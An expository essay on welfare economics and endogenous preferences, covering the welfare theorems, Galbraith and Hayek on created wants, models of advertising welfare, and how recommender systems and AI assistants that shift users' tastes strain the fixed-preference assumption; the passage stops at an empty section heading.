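# AI-shaped preferences and the fixed-preference assumption in welfare economics

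## What welfare economics assumes about preferences

Welfare economics judges whether one state of an economy is better than another for the people who live in it, usually by what those people want. An outcome counts as efficient when nobody can gain, by their own preferences, without somebody else losing by theirs. Economists take those preferences as fixed before the inquiry begins, an assumption they have argued over for at least a century. Software that selects, recommends and converses raises new questions in this debate because it may change what its users want while it serves them.

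Valerie Peter, for example, had never liked legwarmers, but she felt compelled to buy a pair in late 2021, when they became fashionable on Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest, where software picks posts for each user. She told her story to Kyle Chayka for *Filterworld*, his book on algorithms and culture. *Are TikTok and Instagram dulling your taste?* (2024), a review of the book in the Los Angeles Times, quotes her complaint: "I just want to know that what I like is what I actually like."

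If Peter came to enjoy the legwarmers, the purchase was a good one by her later tastes but a waste of money by her earlier ones. An economist who sees only the sale records a gain for both buyer and seller, because both were willing. The reviewer doubts that algorithms deserve most of the blame for sameness of taste, and attributes more of it to the presence of other people online. Fashions did spread before there were feeds, and one anecdote cannot settle why Peter bought the legwarmers. But whatever the reason, anyone judging whether the purchase made her better off has to choose which of her preferences to use, and the standard theory has no procedure for choosing.

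### Prices, preferences and the two theorems

A preference here means a person's ranking of outcomes, all things considered. It depends on her tastes, which are what she values for its own sake, and on her beliefs about the options. A utility function represents this ranking with numbers, assigning higher numbers to outcomes she ranks higher. In this theory, only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling all of them leaves the ranking unchanged.

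A competitive equilibrium consists of a set of prices and an allocation, which specifies what each person consumes and what each firm produces. Consumers and firms all take the prices as given. Each firm earns the highest profit it can at those prices, and each consumer holds a bundle of goods that she ranks at least as high as any other she could afford with her initial endowment and her share of the firms' profits. People consume no more of any good than endowments and production supply.

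An allocation is Pareto efficient, or Pareto optimal, when no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off, judged by their own preferences. The lecture slides *GE Analysis* (2025) describe this as a minimal requirement that resources not be wasted. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen points out that a person who starts with little may still be poor after every beneficial trade has taken place, and may reasonably be unimpressed by the result.

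The first theorem of welfare economics is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under three conditions. Markets must be complete, so that people can trade everything they care about. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given. Preferences must also be locally non-satiated, which means that however good a person's bundle is, she ranks some bundle very close to it higher.

The University of Pittsburgh lecture *First Welfare Theorem* (2018) writes each person's preferences as a ranking of her own bundles. The ranking does not depend on prices, other people's actions or the allocation as a whole. The lecture notes that this notation implies another condition, the absence of externalities. An externality is present whenever someone's preferences or profits depend on more than their own choices.

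The second theorem is the converse. Under stronger conditions, a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth through lump-sum transfers, which are grants and taxes that do not depend on anything a person does. The transfers are necessary because an efficient allocation may give someone a bundle she could not afford from her own endowment. The taxes fund the grants, so the transfers add up to zero.

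Preferences and production possibilities must also be convex. Preferences are convex if a person who ranks two bundles at least as high as a third also ranks any mixture of the two at least as high as the third. Without convexity, there may be an efficient allocation that no prices can sustain, because at any prices somebody would rather buy something else. The theorem also requires a technical condition for people whose wealth would be zero at the sustaining prices. It is appealing because it seems to let policymakers settle the distribution by transfers and leave the rest to trade.

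### Why the first theorem is true

The proof is by contradiction, with all costs calculated at the equilibrium prices. Going through it step by step shows where preferences enter.

1. Suppose that an equilibrium is not efficient. Then some feasible alternative gives one person, call her Ann, a bundle she ranks above the one she bought, and gives everyone else a bundle they rank no lower than theirs. (Uses the preference ranking.)
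2. Ann's new bundle costs more than her budget. If she could have afforded it she would have bought it, since she bought the bundle she ranked highest among those within her means. (Uses the preference ranking.)
3. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least their whole budget. If Bob's cost less, he would have money to spare, and by non-satiation there would be a bundle close by, still affordable, that he ranks above the new one and therefore above the one he bought. He would have bought that. (Uses the preference ranking.)
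4. Adding up, everyone's new consumption costs more than everyone's budgets put together. (Arithmetic.)
5. The budgets put together equal the value of all endowments plus the firms' equilibrium profits, because people own everything there is. (Accounting.)
6. The firms already earn as much as they can at these prices, so their production plans in the alternative earn no more. The new consumption therefore costs more than the endowments and the alternative's production are worth. (Profit maximization.)
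7. But a feasible alternative cannot use up more of any good than endowments and production supply, and no price is negative, so it cannot cost more than they are worth. This contradicts line 6, and so no such alternative exists. (Feasibility.)

Let p be the prices, x the total consumption in the alternative, ω the total endowment, y* total production in equilibrium and y total production in the alternative. Lines 2 to 6 give p·x > p·ω + p·y* ≥ p·ω + p·y, but feasibility requires p·x ≤ p·ω + p·y.

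The proof uses Ann's preference ranking only in its first three lines, and the rest deals with sums of money. Those three lines rely on the unstated assumption that the ranking Ann used to choose in the market is also the ranking that determines whether the alternative is better for her. Endogenous preferences, which depend on the outcomes, institutions or technologies being judged, put that assumption in doubt.

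Two economies from the same lecture show how the argument fails when preferences lack the shape it requires. Each has two people and two goods, with two units of each good in total and a price of 1 per unit.

In one of them, one person's utility is 7 whatever she gets, so she is indifferent between all bundles. The other person's utility is the product of the amounts he holds. They trade to an equilibrium in which each has one unit of each good. Handing everything to him would raise his utility from 1 to 4 and leave hers at 7. Her new bundle would be empty and cost zero, which is below her budget of 2, so line 3 is false for her. The non-satiation assumption is meant to exclude preferences like hers.

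In the other economy, A's utility is the product of her amounts of the two goods minus B's amount of the first good. B cares only about his own bundle. The market again leaves each with one unit of each good, which gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. If A instead gets 5/4 units of the first good and 2/3 of the second, and B gets the remaining 3/4 and 4/3, B's utility is still 1 and A's rises to 1/12. A's new bundle costs 23/12, which is less than her budget of 2, so she could have afforded it in the market. She did not buy it because the improvement comes from B consuming less of the first good, which she had no way to buy. The proof fails because line 2 assumes that whatever makes a person better off is something she could have put in her own basket.

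### One ranking, three jobs

In the theorems, a preference is a formal object. When economists apply the theorems to people, they use the same ranking for three different purposes.

If economists know how a shopper ranks bundles of goods, they can predict what she will buy when prices change. *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* argues that preferences are states of mind which combine with beliefs to cause choices. The rival approach, revealed preference, infers the ranking from the choices themselves, so somebody who takes x when y was available has shown a preference for x. Sen objects that on this definition anyone who chooses consistently counts as maximizing her own utility, whether she is an egoist or an altruist. Only the consistency of her choices can then be tested, and that is hard to do when she makes them at different times. If a shopper passes over legwarmers one year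 and buys them the next, either she is inconsistent or her preferences are changing, and Sen notes that the two are hard to tell apart.

Preference rankings are also part of the definition of Pareto efficiency, which counts people as better or worse off by their own preferences. For this purpose, the rankings do not have to predict anything or reflect what is good for anyone. The proof holds for any rankings that meet the theorem's conditions, even ones that are foolish or harmful to the people who hold them.

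Finally, welfare economics treats a person's ranking as authoritative about what is good for her. This is why the theorems matter outside economics, since few people would care about efficiency if preferences had no bearing on how well lives go. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out several reasons for granting this authority. On one view, being well off just means getting what one prefers. Other defenses allow that a person may be wrong about her own good, but say an economist may still defer to her out of respect for her autonomy or humility about how much an outsider can know. A further defense, which Thoma takes from the economist Robert Sugden, treats each citizen as the proper audience for economic advice, so a policy has to make sense to her in terms of her own interests.

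When outside influence has changed a preference, the case for deferring to it depends on which of these reasons we rely on. The argument from humility is that a person usually knows her own mind better than an official does, which may still be true after a seller has influenced it. The argument from autonomy is easier to challenge, because it assumes that the ranking is in some sense hers.

Sen's best-known criticism is that economic theory uses one ranking to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his view of what ought to be done and his actual behavior. A man with no use for these distinctions, Sen writes in a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, "must be a bit of a fool." People vote, give to charity and keep promises for reasons other than their own welfare, so even when preferences stay fixed, a ranking that predicts their conduct well may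 measure their welfare badly. The problem gets worse when preferences change. A shopper's later ranking is the better guide to what she will buy next, but that does not make it the better guide to whether the change did her good.

### Consumer sovereignty and the division of labor

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' own choices should decide what is produced and what counts as good for them. The economist William Harold Hutt coined the term. In his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*, he defined the consumer as sovereign so long as he has not handed over to political institutions the power he exercises by demanding goods or refusing to demand them. *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2020) quotes a reviewer for *The Economic Journal* who admitted that he could not understand the phrase. The idea nonetheless became a widespread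 assumption of economic theory.

Desmarais-Tremblay traces Hutt's concept of consumers' sovereignty to an analogy between buying goods and voting in a democracy. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt cared chiefly about who exercises power in a free society and paid only passing attention to efficiency or to maximizing consumers' welfare, although a modern textbook would lead a reader to expect those reasons. Consumers' sovereignty can therefore be defended on the ground that buyers know what is good for them, or on the ground that nobody else should be trusted with the decision. Many liberals accept the second argument while doubting the first.

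Neither argument explains where wants come from, and economists have mostly left that question alone. Frank Knight (1922) observed in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* that economists accepted no data more unquestioningly than human wants. He also warned that factors that stay constant over a short period must be treated as variables over a longer one. On Thoma's account, the traditional approach treats preferences as primitives and their formation as a black box.

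The classic defense of treating preferences as fixed is Milton Friedman's, which Albert and Hahnel quote at length and then reject in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. Friedman calls it a division of labor. "The economist has little to say about the formation of wants," he writes; that subject belongs to the psychologist, and the economist's task is to trace what follows from whatever wants people have. He treats fixed wants as an abstraction, justified like any other by what it helps explain and predict, and does not claim that wants never change.

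This is a reasonable defense of one of the three jobs. Over a month or a year, a model of the demand for bread loses little by ignoring how people came to like bread. But the defense has a limit even on Friedman's own criterion. Albert and Hahnel cite the economist C. C. von Weizsäcker, who distinguished two kinds of influence on taste. In his view, economists can safely ignore influences that have little to do with economic variables, but a model that omits influences such as profit-seeking advertising will produce false predictions.

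Friedman's defense also does not cover the other two jobs. Even if a model that holds wants fixed forecasts sales perfectly, its accuracy is no evidence that satisfying those wants is good for the people who have them, because that is a claim about value. Albert and Hahnel go further. They think that comparing the welfare effects of whole economic systems depends largely on having a theory of how preferences form. Even if one doesn't fully accept their view, the division of labor is safe only while wants form outside the market under study.

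### How software reaches wants

Several kinds of software now fall on both sides of Friedman's line because they supply goods and also shape the setting in which people come to want them.

A recommender system, such as those used by Netflix, Spotify and TikTok, selects and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. The Los Angeles Times review describes a loop in which users supply data, the platform uses the data to adapt to them, and what it shows them then adapts them to the platform. According to Chayka, the platform earns its money from time spent, through targeted advertising, so it shows users what holds their attention. Peter came across her legwarmers in feeds of this kind.

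A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers requests in ordinary language. People ask it to explain a product, compare two jobs or plan a holiday, and some assistants can also search, book and buy for a principal, the person the system acts for. Unlike a feed, which mostly arranges what other people have made, an assistant composes its own reasons and can reply to objections. It can therefore influence a person's view of an option while she is still deciding.

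Personalization means fitting content, offers or wording to one person using data about her. Either kind of system can do this. For example, a personalized service can show each person a different coat, along with the argument for it that seems most likely to persuade that person, whereas a shop window shows every passer-by the same coat.

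## What the welfare theorems say when the market changes what people want

A service that shows someone coats every day may change how much she likes coats. To see how this affects the two welfare theorems, we can write her utility as u(x; θ), where x is her bundle of goods and θ is her tastes. Standard theory treats θ as a constant, so economists leave it out. Here θ depends on what an AI system does, such as which posts it selects for a feed. We hold beliefs constant throughout so that only tastes change.

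For any fixed θ, the proof of the first theorem works as before. If people have tastes θ₁, the economy reaches an outcome that is efficient by θ₁, and likewise for θ₂. But the theorem only compares an equilibrium with other allocations judged by the same tastes, so it cannot rank the θ₁ outcome against the θ₂ outcome.

Comparing the utility numbers directly does not help, because only their order within each function has meaning. Doubling every number in u(x; θ₂) would change none of her choices but could reverse a comparison with u(x; θ₁). An AI system could therefore move everyone from θ₁ to θ₂, and an economist testing for efficiency would find the outcome efficient both before and after.

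### Ann and Ben

Let x and y now be two goods. Ann owns 10 units of x and Ben owns 10 units of y. Both have the utility function √(xy), so they spend half their income on each good. At a price of one y for one x, Ann sells Ben 5 units of x for 5 units of y. Each then holds (5, 5) and has a utility of 5.

An AI system then shifts Ann's utility to x^0.2·y^0.8, so that she spends only a fifth of her income on x. Her income comes from her 10 units of x, so she keeps 2 and sells 8. Ben still spends half his income, 5 units of y, on x. Eight units of x now sell for 5 of y, so the price of x falls from 1 to 0.625. Ann ends up with (2, 5) and Ben with (8, 5).

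This outcome is efficient by the new tastes. Ann would trade y for a little more x at a rate of up to (0.2/0.8)·(y/x) = 0.625. Ben's rate is y/x, which is also 0.625, so they have no reason to trade further. By Ann's old tastes, her rate would be 2.5. If Ben gave her one unit of x for one unit of y, her utility by those tastes would rise from 3.16 to 3.46, and Ben's would rise from 6.32 to 6.48. The outcome is therefore inefficient by the old tastes, even though the same swap would make Ann worse off by her new ones.

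Ann is also worse off than she was at (5, 5). Her utility falls from 5 to 3.16 by the old tastes and from 5 to 4.16 by the new ones. Ben gains, so neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other.

Ann loses because the price of what she sells has fallen. Her 10 units of x were worth 10 units of y and are now worth 6.25. This is only one possible result of a change in tastes, and small alterations to the example give different results. The table adds a case in which Ann starts with the 10 units of y and Ben with the x, and another in which Ann is one of so many traders that her purchases do not affect the price.

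| Situation | Price of x in y | Ann holds | Ann's utility, old tastes | Ann's utility, new tastes | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After it, Ann sells x | 0.625 | (2, 5) | 3.16 | 4.16 | 6.32 |
| After it, Ann sells y | 0.4 | (5, 8) | 6.32 | 7.28 | 3.16 |
| After it, large market | 1 | (2, 8) | 4 | 6.06 | 5 |

If Ann sells y, the same change of taste makes her better off by both standards and Ben worse off. In the large market the two standards conflict, because Ann could have afforded either bundle both before and after the shift, and each set of tastes ranks the bundle she chose under it higher. A single user of a recommender system is probably usually in this position, although a system that shifted millions of people's tastes in the same direction would also change prices.

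### People who choose their own tastes

The economist Herbert Gintis studied changing preferences in *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (1972) and in *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences* (1974), which is about the economics of education. Albert and Hahnel set out his argument in detail. Gintis points out that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may wish she liked poetry more, because it is cheap and the people who love it seem to get a great deal from it. Acquiring the taste takes effort and means giving up other things. So in any period she is deciding both what to consume and what kind of person to become. Her purchases may therefore look inconsistent even if she is following a plan.

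Gintis concluded that welfare economics was biased because it judged institutions by how well they satisfied people's present wants and ignored their effect on future wants. He compared Alcoholics Anonymous with a steel plant. Both achieve something individuals could not achieve alone, but only the steel plant's product appears in the usual accounts.

According to Albert and Hahnel, Gintis also believed that endogenous preferences made the first theorem false. He expected such economies to have several equilibria and thought a planning board would have to choose an efficient one.

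Albert and Hahnel accept the criticism of how economists judge institutions but reject the claim about the theorem. In their model, a person's utility in each period depends on her personality, skills, knowledge and values. These characteristics play the part of θ and depend on what she consumed and what work she did in earlier periods. The model also assumes that she knows exactly how each choice will change her, so she can rank whole lives by adding up the utility of every period, discounted if she cares less about the future. This ranking stays fixed even as her tastes change, so the ordinary proof applies. If there are several equilibria, all of them are efficient and nobody needs a planning board.

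They reach a similar result for the second theorem, but warn that its convexity condition becomes less plausible. A few music lessons may do little for anyone, while years of lessons may lead to a lifetime of enjoying concerts. Someone might then prefer a serious commitment to either music or sport over half of each. If so, the second theorem no longer applies, and there may be no equilibrium.

Albert and Hahnel themselves call the efficiency result rather trivial. If a market gives people whatever they want, it can also give them the tastes they want. But the result does not cover Ann, because people in the model shape their own tastes, while the system that changed hers belongs to someone else. Albert and Hahnel also leave advertising out of their analysis and assume no externalities. Adding up utilities across a life also treats a unit of satisfaction before a change of taste as equal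 to a unit after it. That comparison is not possible if only the order of the utility numbers has meaning.

### How adaptation magnifies a wrong price

Albert and Hahnel think endogenous preferences matter most when a market is already failing for another reason. They suppose that an activity is priced above what it costs society to supply. People do less of it, as standard theory predicts. Those who foresee the high price also have a reason to avoid developing a taste for it.

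Suppose someone would go to 10 − p concerts a year at a price of p, and that each concert costs society 4. At the right price, which is 4, she goes to 6 concerts. If the price is 6, she goes to 4. But if she expected the high price when she was young, she may have taken fewer music lessons and played more sport. Her demand is then lower at every price, say 9 − p, and she goes to only 3. The shortfall is 3 concerts, while an economist who treated her tastes as fixed would have predicted 2.

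Albert and Hahnel prove that this is the only one of five possible responses that makes sense for such a person. Given the price, she does better by adapting, but when everyone adapts, production moves further from what would have been efficient. They also show that the gap grows over time, because people have more periods in which to adapt. They measure the gap in quantities of goods, so the proof does not show how much happiness anyone loses.

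Part of the loss can also go unnoticed. An economist who later takes the demand of 9 − p as given will conclude that the right number of concerts is 5 and again see a shortfall of only 2. The concertgoer may not notice the rest of the loss either, since she is getting roughly what she now wants. However, she would have to have adapted without realizing it, or have forgotten that she adapted, which fits badly with the perfect foresight assumed in the rest of the argument.

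The same reasoning implies that people would develop a taste for things that are too cheap. A free, ad-funded feed might be an example, if its price is below its full cost to society. The theorem would then give the direction of the change in tastes but not its size.

### Influence as an externality

In 2026 Elija Perrier published two papers under the main title *Post-AGI Economies*. The April paper revises the first welfare theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The June paper revises the second theorem for the same kind of economy. Unlike Albert and Hahnel, Perrier allows one party to change another's preferences.

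In the April paper, a person's welfare depends on her goods, her rights and the state of public institutions, including any rules on manipulation. An "autonomy externality" occurs when someone else's action affects her welfare in a way that no price, assigned right or legal protection covers. Perrier's example is an AI company that sells a service and also runs technology that alters its customers' preferences. The market for the service may clear at a low price while the customers are made worse off.

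The June paper defines a narrower "manipulation externality". Perrier describes a process that turns a person's history, including the information she has encountered, into her preferences. A manipulation externality is someone else's action that changes this process. It undermines the second theorem if it alters which affordable bundles she ranks above the one intended for her, and if nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated or regulated the change. Changes in preferences that come from public information or a person's own legitimate learning do not count, but the definition includes no test for whether learning is legitimate.

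An ordinary externality, such as factory smoke, does not change the neighbors' preferences. The neighbors still rank clean air above dirty air, and an economist can use that ranking to measure the harm and set a tax. Manipulation changes the preferences themselves, so in Perrier's words, "the affected party is the very thing used to evaluate welfare."

Ann's case in the large market shows why timing matters for the second theorem. Suppose a government wants her to end up with (5, 5). At a price of 1 she will buy that bundle herself, so she needs no transfer. If an AI system changes her tastes after the government sets its plan but before she trades, she will instead buy (2, 8), which costs the same. The plan then fails even though her income and the price are unchanged.

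Each paper lists seven conditions, some of them familiar from the original theorems. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Conditions for the first theorem | Conditions for the second theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | The answer is settled before trading | The answer is the same in every setting where the plan has to work |
| Rights | Each right that affects welfare has a price, an assignment or legal protection | Rights that money cannot replace have an assignment or protection |
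| Influence on preferences | Nobody can manipulate others without compensation or regulation | Nobody can do so between the transfers and trading |
| AI systems as agents | If a system's goals differ from its principal's welfare, prices account for the gap and correct its choices | If a system has several rankings, a stable rule selects one; changes it makes to itself are irrelevant, priced or regulated |
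| Verification | Quality, origin, liability and alignment have prices or fall under institutional rules | Institutions can detect outcomes that only look like the intended one |
| Standard conditions | People take prices as given; welfare is continuous and locally non-satiated | Supporting prices exist, for instance because of convexity |

The April paper's conditions are jointly sufficient for efficiency. If one fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The June paper's conditions are necessary for the standard method of supporting an outcome with prices and transfers, but Perrier does not rule out other methods.

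Both papers are recent theory, and Perrier tests neither with data. They are most useful for identifying which assumption a particular technology breaks. Even if all the conditions for the first theorem hold, the resulting allocation is efficient under one fixed set of institutions, and Perrier notes that it may be inferior to what another set would allow. This limitation is similar to the one we met with θ.

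### Ranking bundles and tastes together

Albert and Hahnel's ranking of lives is one version of the main repair economists have proposed. The repair gives each person a fixed ranking over pairs of a bundle and the tastes with which she would consume it. V(x, θ) represents this ranking, where x is again a whole bundle and θ is her tastes. Ann could then compare having (5, 5) with her old tastes to having (2, 8) with her new ones. If she could also choose between such pairs in the market, the first theorem would apply to them.

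Robert Pollak, whom Albert and Hahnel also discuss, calls this an unconditional ranking. An ordinary ranking of goods is conditional, because it takes the person's tastes as given. Pollak argues that welfare analysis needs unconditional rankings but that no one can infer them from what people buy.

Suppose V(x, θ) = u(x; θ) + c(θ), where c(θ) is the value Ann places on having tastes θ. For any given tastes, c is the same for every bundle in the shop, so it doesn't affect what she buys. If c is zero for her old tastes, then in the large market the old pair scores 5 and the new pair scores 6.06 + c, where c is now the value for her new tastes. If she dislikes her new tastes enough for c to be below −1.06, the change has made her worse off. If c is zero, the change has made her better off, but she buys exactly the same goods in both cases.

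Even if we could discover V, people would have to know where their choices were leading them. Pollak describes a nonsmoker who would refuse to smoke three packs a day but is willing to try half a pack. Once he is used to that, he prefers a whole pack, and he eventually reaches three. He welcomes every step, but Pollak is unwilling to conclude that he is better off. Someone who accepts one recommendation after another may be in a similar position.

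Albert and Hahnel reply that welfare economics already assumes perfect knowledge of future prices, and that assuming knowledge of future tastes is similar. This is reasonable for working out what follows from fully informed choice, but less so for judging actual markets. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argues that people acquire most of their preferences much as they acquire an accent, rather than choosing them in pursuit of a goal. Predicting how a personalized feed will change her tastes is harder still for a user, since she would have to know what the system was going to show her.

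The repair also requires V to stay fixed. A feed that can make someone like legwarmers might also make her want to be the kind of person who likes them. Her ranking of pairs would then depend on θ, and the original problem would return at a higher level. Adding a further ranking above V helps only if there is reason to think the feed cannot change that ranking too. People's views about who they want to be may well change more slowly than their taste in clothes, in which case V could be stable enough for judging a short-lived influence. But Gintis claimed only that people have "at least a vague set" of such preferences, and a vague ranking may leave many pairs uncompared.

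Finally, the influence must have a price. The first theorem's proof assumes that Ann could have bought anything that would make her better off, so she must be able to pay to keep her old tastes or demand payment for giving them up. Perrier's April paper proposes a corrective price of this kind that would charge whoever exerts the influence for its effect on the other person's welfare.

Setting it is difficult. In the large market, Ann starts with an income worth 10 units of y. After the shift, she would need 12.5 to be as well off as before by her old tastes, because she would spend it on 2.5 units of x and 10 of y, which gives her the same utility as before, √(2.5 × 10) = 5. The owner of the AI system would therefore owe her 2.5. By her new tastes, an income of about 8.25 would be enough, so she could pay the owner 1.75 for the change and be no worse off. Who should pay whom thus depends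 on which tastes are used. Knowing V would settle this, but V cannot be inferred from the market.

A market for influence would also be a poor fit for the first theorem, which requires buyers and sellers to take prices as given. Personalized influence on Ann is a product made by one company for one customer, so the two would have to bargain over it. Ann would need to bargain before the influence began and have some way to check afterward whether the company had kept its word. Perrier's conditions allow regulation to replace the price. But the theorem only covers comparisons of outcomes under fixed rules, so a government cannot use it to choose which rules to adopt.

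## Whether wants created by sellers count

Companies tried to change what people want long before they had software for it, and economists have argued about the results mainly as a question about advertising. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, made the best-known case against counting wants of this kind. His argument has five steps:

1. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies. This happens passively, when people come to want what their neighbors have bought, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
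2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.
3. So the wants that production creates are not urgent.
4. The case for producing more rests on the urgency of the wants that the extra goods would satisfy.
5. So satisfying wants that production has itself created is no reason to produce more.

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. If the demons come from outside, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons." Galbraith objects only when the process that satisfies a want also creates it. He has no objection to silly wants as such, and he grants that a society can have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins.

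Galbraith separately supports step 3 by arguing that a want that advertising can create cannot be very pressing, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This is a weak argument, because a patient may need someone to tell her about a drug that would save her life. However, a drug company that told her about it would be changing her beliefs, and Galbraith is mostly concerned with new desires.

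Galbraith's formal conclusion is more cautious than his story of the demons. He says only that we can no longer assume welfare is greater when production is higher, because it may be the same. Suppose people have 100 units of goods and want 150. If production rises to 120 and wants rise to 170, they are still 50 short. If wants rise only to 160, the shortfall drops to 40. Even if the shortfall is the right measure of welfare, whether higher production raises welfare depends on how fast wants grow, and Galbraith has no estimate of that.

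### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agrees with Galbraith that production creates many wants, but denies that satisfying them is therefore worth little. He thinks only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn all the others by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, so literature creates the wants it satisfies, and by Galbraith's reasoning it would be worth very little. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and few people think this makes the taste less valuable.

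Hayek also thinks Galbraith's wording hides the difference between wants that depend on production and wants that a producer decides. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could "deliberately determine" what consumers want, but he denies that any producer can. Each seller competes with others for the same customers, and consumers learn from one another. Even if a person faced pressure from only one seller, Hayek expects that the example of the people around her would soon outweigh it.

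I think the literature example refutes step 2, but a weaker version of Galbraith's claim survives. When people pay more for something than it costs to make, economists usually take this as evidence that it was worth making. The evidence is weaker if the seller spent money to make them want it, since they might otherwise have been just as content with something cheaper.

Hayek also overlooks the difference between wants that people learn from society and wants that a seller implants for profit. A teacher earns the same whether or not her pupils go on to buy poetry, so she can choose poems she thinks they will be glad to know. A seller has reason to encourage whichever want is most profitable. That want may still be a good one to have. Publishers make money from the taste for Jane Austen, for example, and her novels are no worse for it. But profit does not guarantee that the buyer gains. When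 a taste spreads among friends, the people who pass it on have usually tried the thing and had no stake in praising it.

Hayek's safeguards also protect some choices better than others. Rival carmakers try to sell a customer different cars, but they all want her to buy a car. Competition therefore protects her choice of brand better than her choice of whether to buy a car at all. The second choice bears more on Galbraith's argument, because he was worried about production as a whole.

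### Why a monopolist may advertise too much

Galbraith and Hayek were arguing about whole classes of wants. Later economists asked whether a little more advertising makes people better or worse off, and the answer depends partly on why people respond to it. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, surveys three views:

- **Persuasive:** advertising changes tastes. It attaches people to brands, which lets sellers charge more.
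- **Informative:** advertising tells buyers what is for sale, where and at what price, so sellers have to compete harder. Phillip Nelson extended this view to advertisements with no factual content. He argued that companies offering the best deals gain most from extra customers, so heavy advertising is itself a sign of a good deal.
- **Complementary:** tastes stay fixed, and people value the advertisement together with the product. For example, a well-advertised watch may bring its owner more prestige.

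Bagwell concludes from the evidence that none of the three views of advertising is right in all settings. Galbraith's complaint about advertising assumes the persuasive view. That view also raises the question of whether to judge welfare by the tastes people had before the advertising or by those they had after it. Dorothea Braithwaite used the earlier tastes in 1928 and found that a monopolist's advertising harms consumers unless the price falls. Dixit and Norman (1978) claimed in *Advertising and Welfare* that the market produces too much advertising even when judged by the tastes the advertising creates.

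To derive their result, let x be the number of units a monopolist sells, p the price, and π its profit after paying for advertising. We choose one set of tastes and use it throughout. V(x) is what x units are worth to buyers, in money, by those tastes. Since buyers pay px, total welfare is

W = V(x) − px + π.

A little more advertising changes the quantity by dx and the price by dp, so

dW = V′(x)dx − p dx − x dp + dπ.

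V′(x) is the value of the last unit. People buy until the last unit is worth just what they pay for it, so V′(x) = p and the first two terms cancel. This leaves

dW = dπ − x dp.

A profit-maximizing monopolist advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point dπ = 0, so the change in welfare is dW = −x dp, where x is the quantity sold and p is the price. If the monopolist sells 1,000 units and the extra advertising raises the price by $0.10, welfare falls by about $100. The extra $100 the company collects on those units helps pay for the campaign, but for society it is only a transfer from buyers to the company, while the campaign uses up labor and materials.

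### Why later tastes give almost the same answer

Dixit and Norman argue that someone can accept the new tastes without welcoming the advertising, and a fuller example shows why. Suppose a cap costs $10 to make and sells for $20. Each further cap is worth one cent less to buyers than the one before, and at $20 they buy 1,000. A campaign costing $201 then makes every cap worth 20 cents more to them. The company maximizes its profit by raising the price to $20.10, and it sells 1,010 caps. It earns $100 more on the first 1,000 and $101 on the extra ten, which exactly covers the campaign.

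By their earlier tastes, buyers lose $100 on the first 1,000 caps and $1.50 on the last ten, which are worth slightly less than they cost. By their later tastes, the last ten are together worth 50 cents more than buyers pay, so the total loss is $99.50. The first 1,000 caps are also worth more by the later tastes, but this increase cancels out because the same tastes are used to value the caps bought before the campaign.

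The loss is larger if the standard is people's tastes before they saw any advertising. Earlier campaigns will already have led them to buy caps worth less to them than the price by those tastes, and a new campaign adds to this excess buying.

All of this assumes that advertising raises the price, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence for that. If the price falls instead, −x dp is positive and the monopolist advertises too little. Dixit and Norman find a stronger case that advertising is excessive when there are several sellers. Bagwell explains that companies then also advertise to take customers from one another, so there may be too much advertising even if prices fall.

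### Two objections

If people enjoy their caps more after the campaign, it seems odd to leave that enjoyment out. According to Bagwell, Fisher and McGowan (1979) raised this objection in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment with the same title as the original paper. They wanted to count advertising's direct effect on what consumers gain from a product, such as the prestige it brings. This means judging the outcome before the campaign by the earlier tastes and the outcome after it by the later ones. The extra 20 cents on each of the first 1,000 caps then counts as a $200 gain. Since the company breaks even, the change for buyers is also the change in total welfare.

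| Tastes used for the outcome before | Tastes used for the outcome after | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | −$101.50 |
| Later | Later | −$99.50 |
| Earlier | Later | +$100.50 |

Dixit and Norman have good reason to require the same tastes on both sides of the comparison, as we saw when comparing Ann's utility under θ₁ with her utility under θ₂. Measuring in dollars does not remove the difficulty. If someone will pay 20 cents more for a cap, she now values caps more relative to other things. This could be because she enjoys wearing a cap more, or because she has become embarrassed to go without one.

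In *Advertising and Welfare*, another comment on the paper, Shapiro (1980) accepts later tastes as the standard but still rejects the result. He points out that the analysis fails with more than one consumer, because it assumes that the people who had the product before the campaign were the right people to have it, judged by tastes after the campaign.

Suppose a cap is worth $20.05 to Al and $12 to Bea, so at $20 only Al buys one. A campaign raises its value to Bea to $32 but doesn't change Al's tastes. When the price rises to $20.10, Bea buys a cap and Al stops. They still own one cap between them, so a calculation based on total sales shows no gain. But by the later tastes, the cap has gone from Al, who values it at $20.05, to Bea, who values it at $32, a gain of $11.95.

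Judged by the earlier tastes, the same switch is a loss of $8.05, so Shapiro's point weakens only the claim about later tastes. The point matters most when a campaign changes a few people's tastes a lot. If everyone's tastes shift slightly, the people who had the product before are still nearly the right people to have it, and the error is small.

### Tastes that never change

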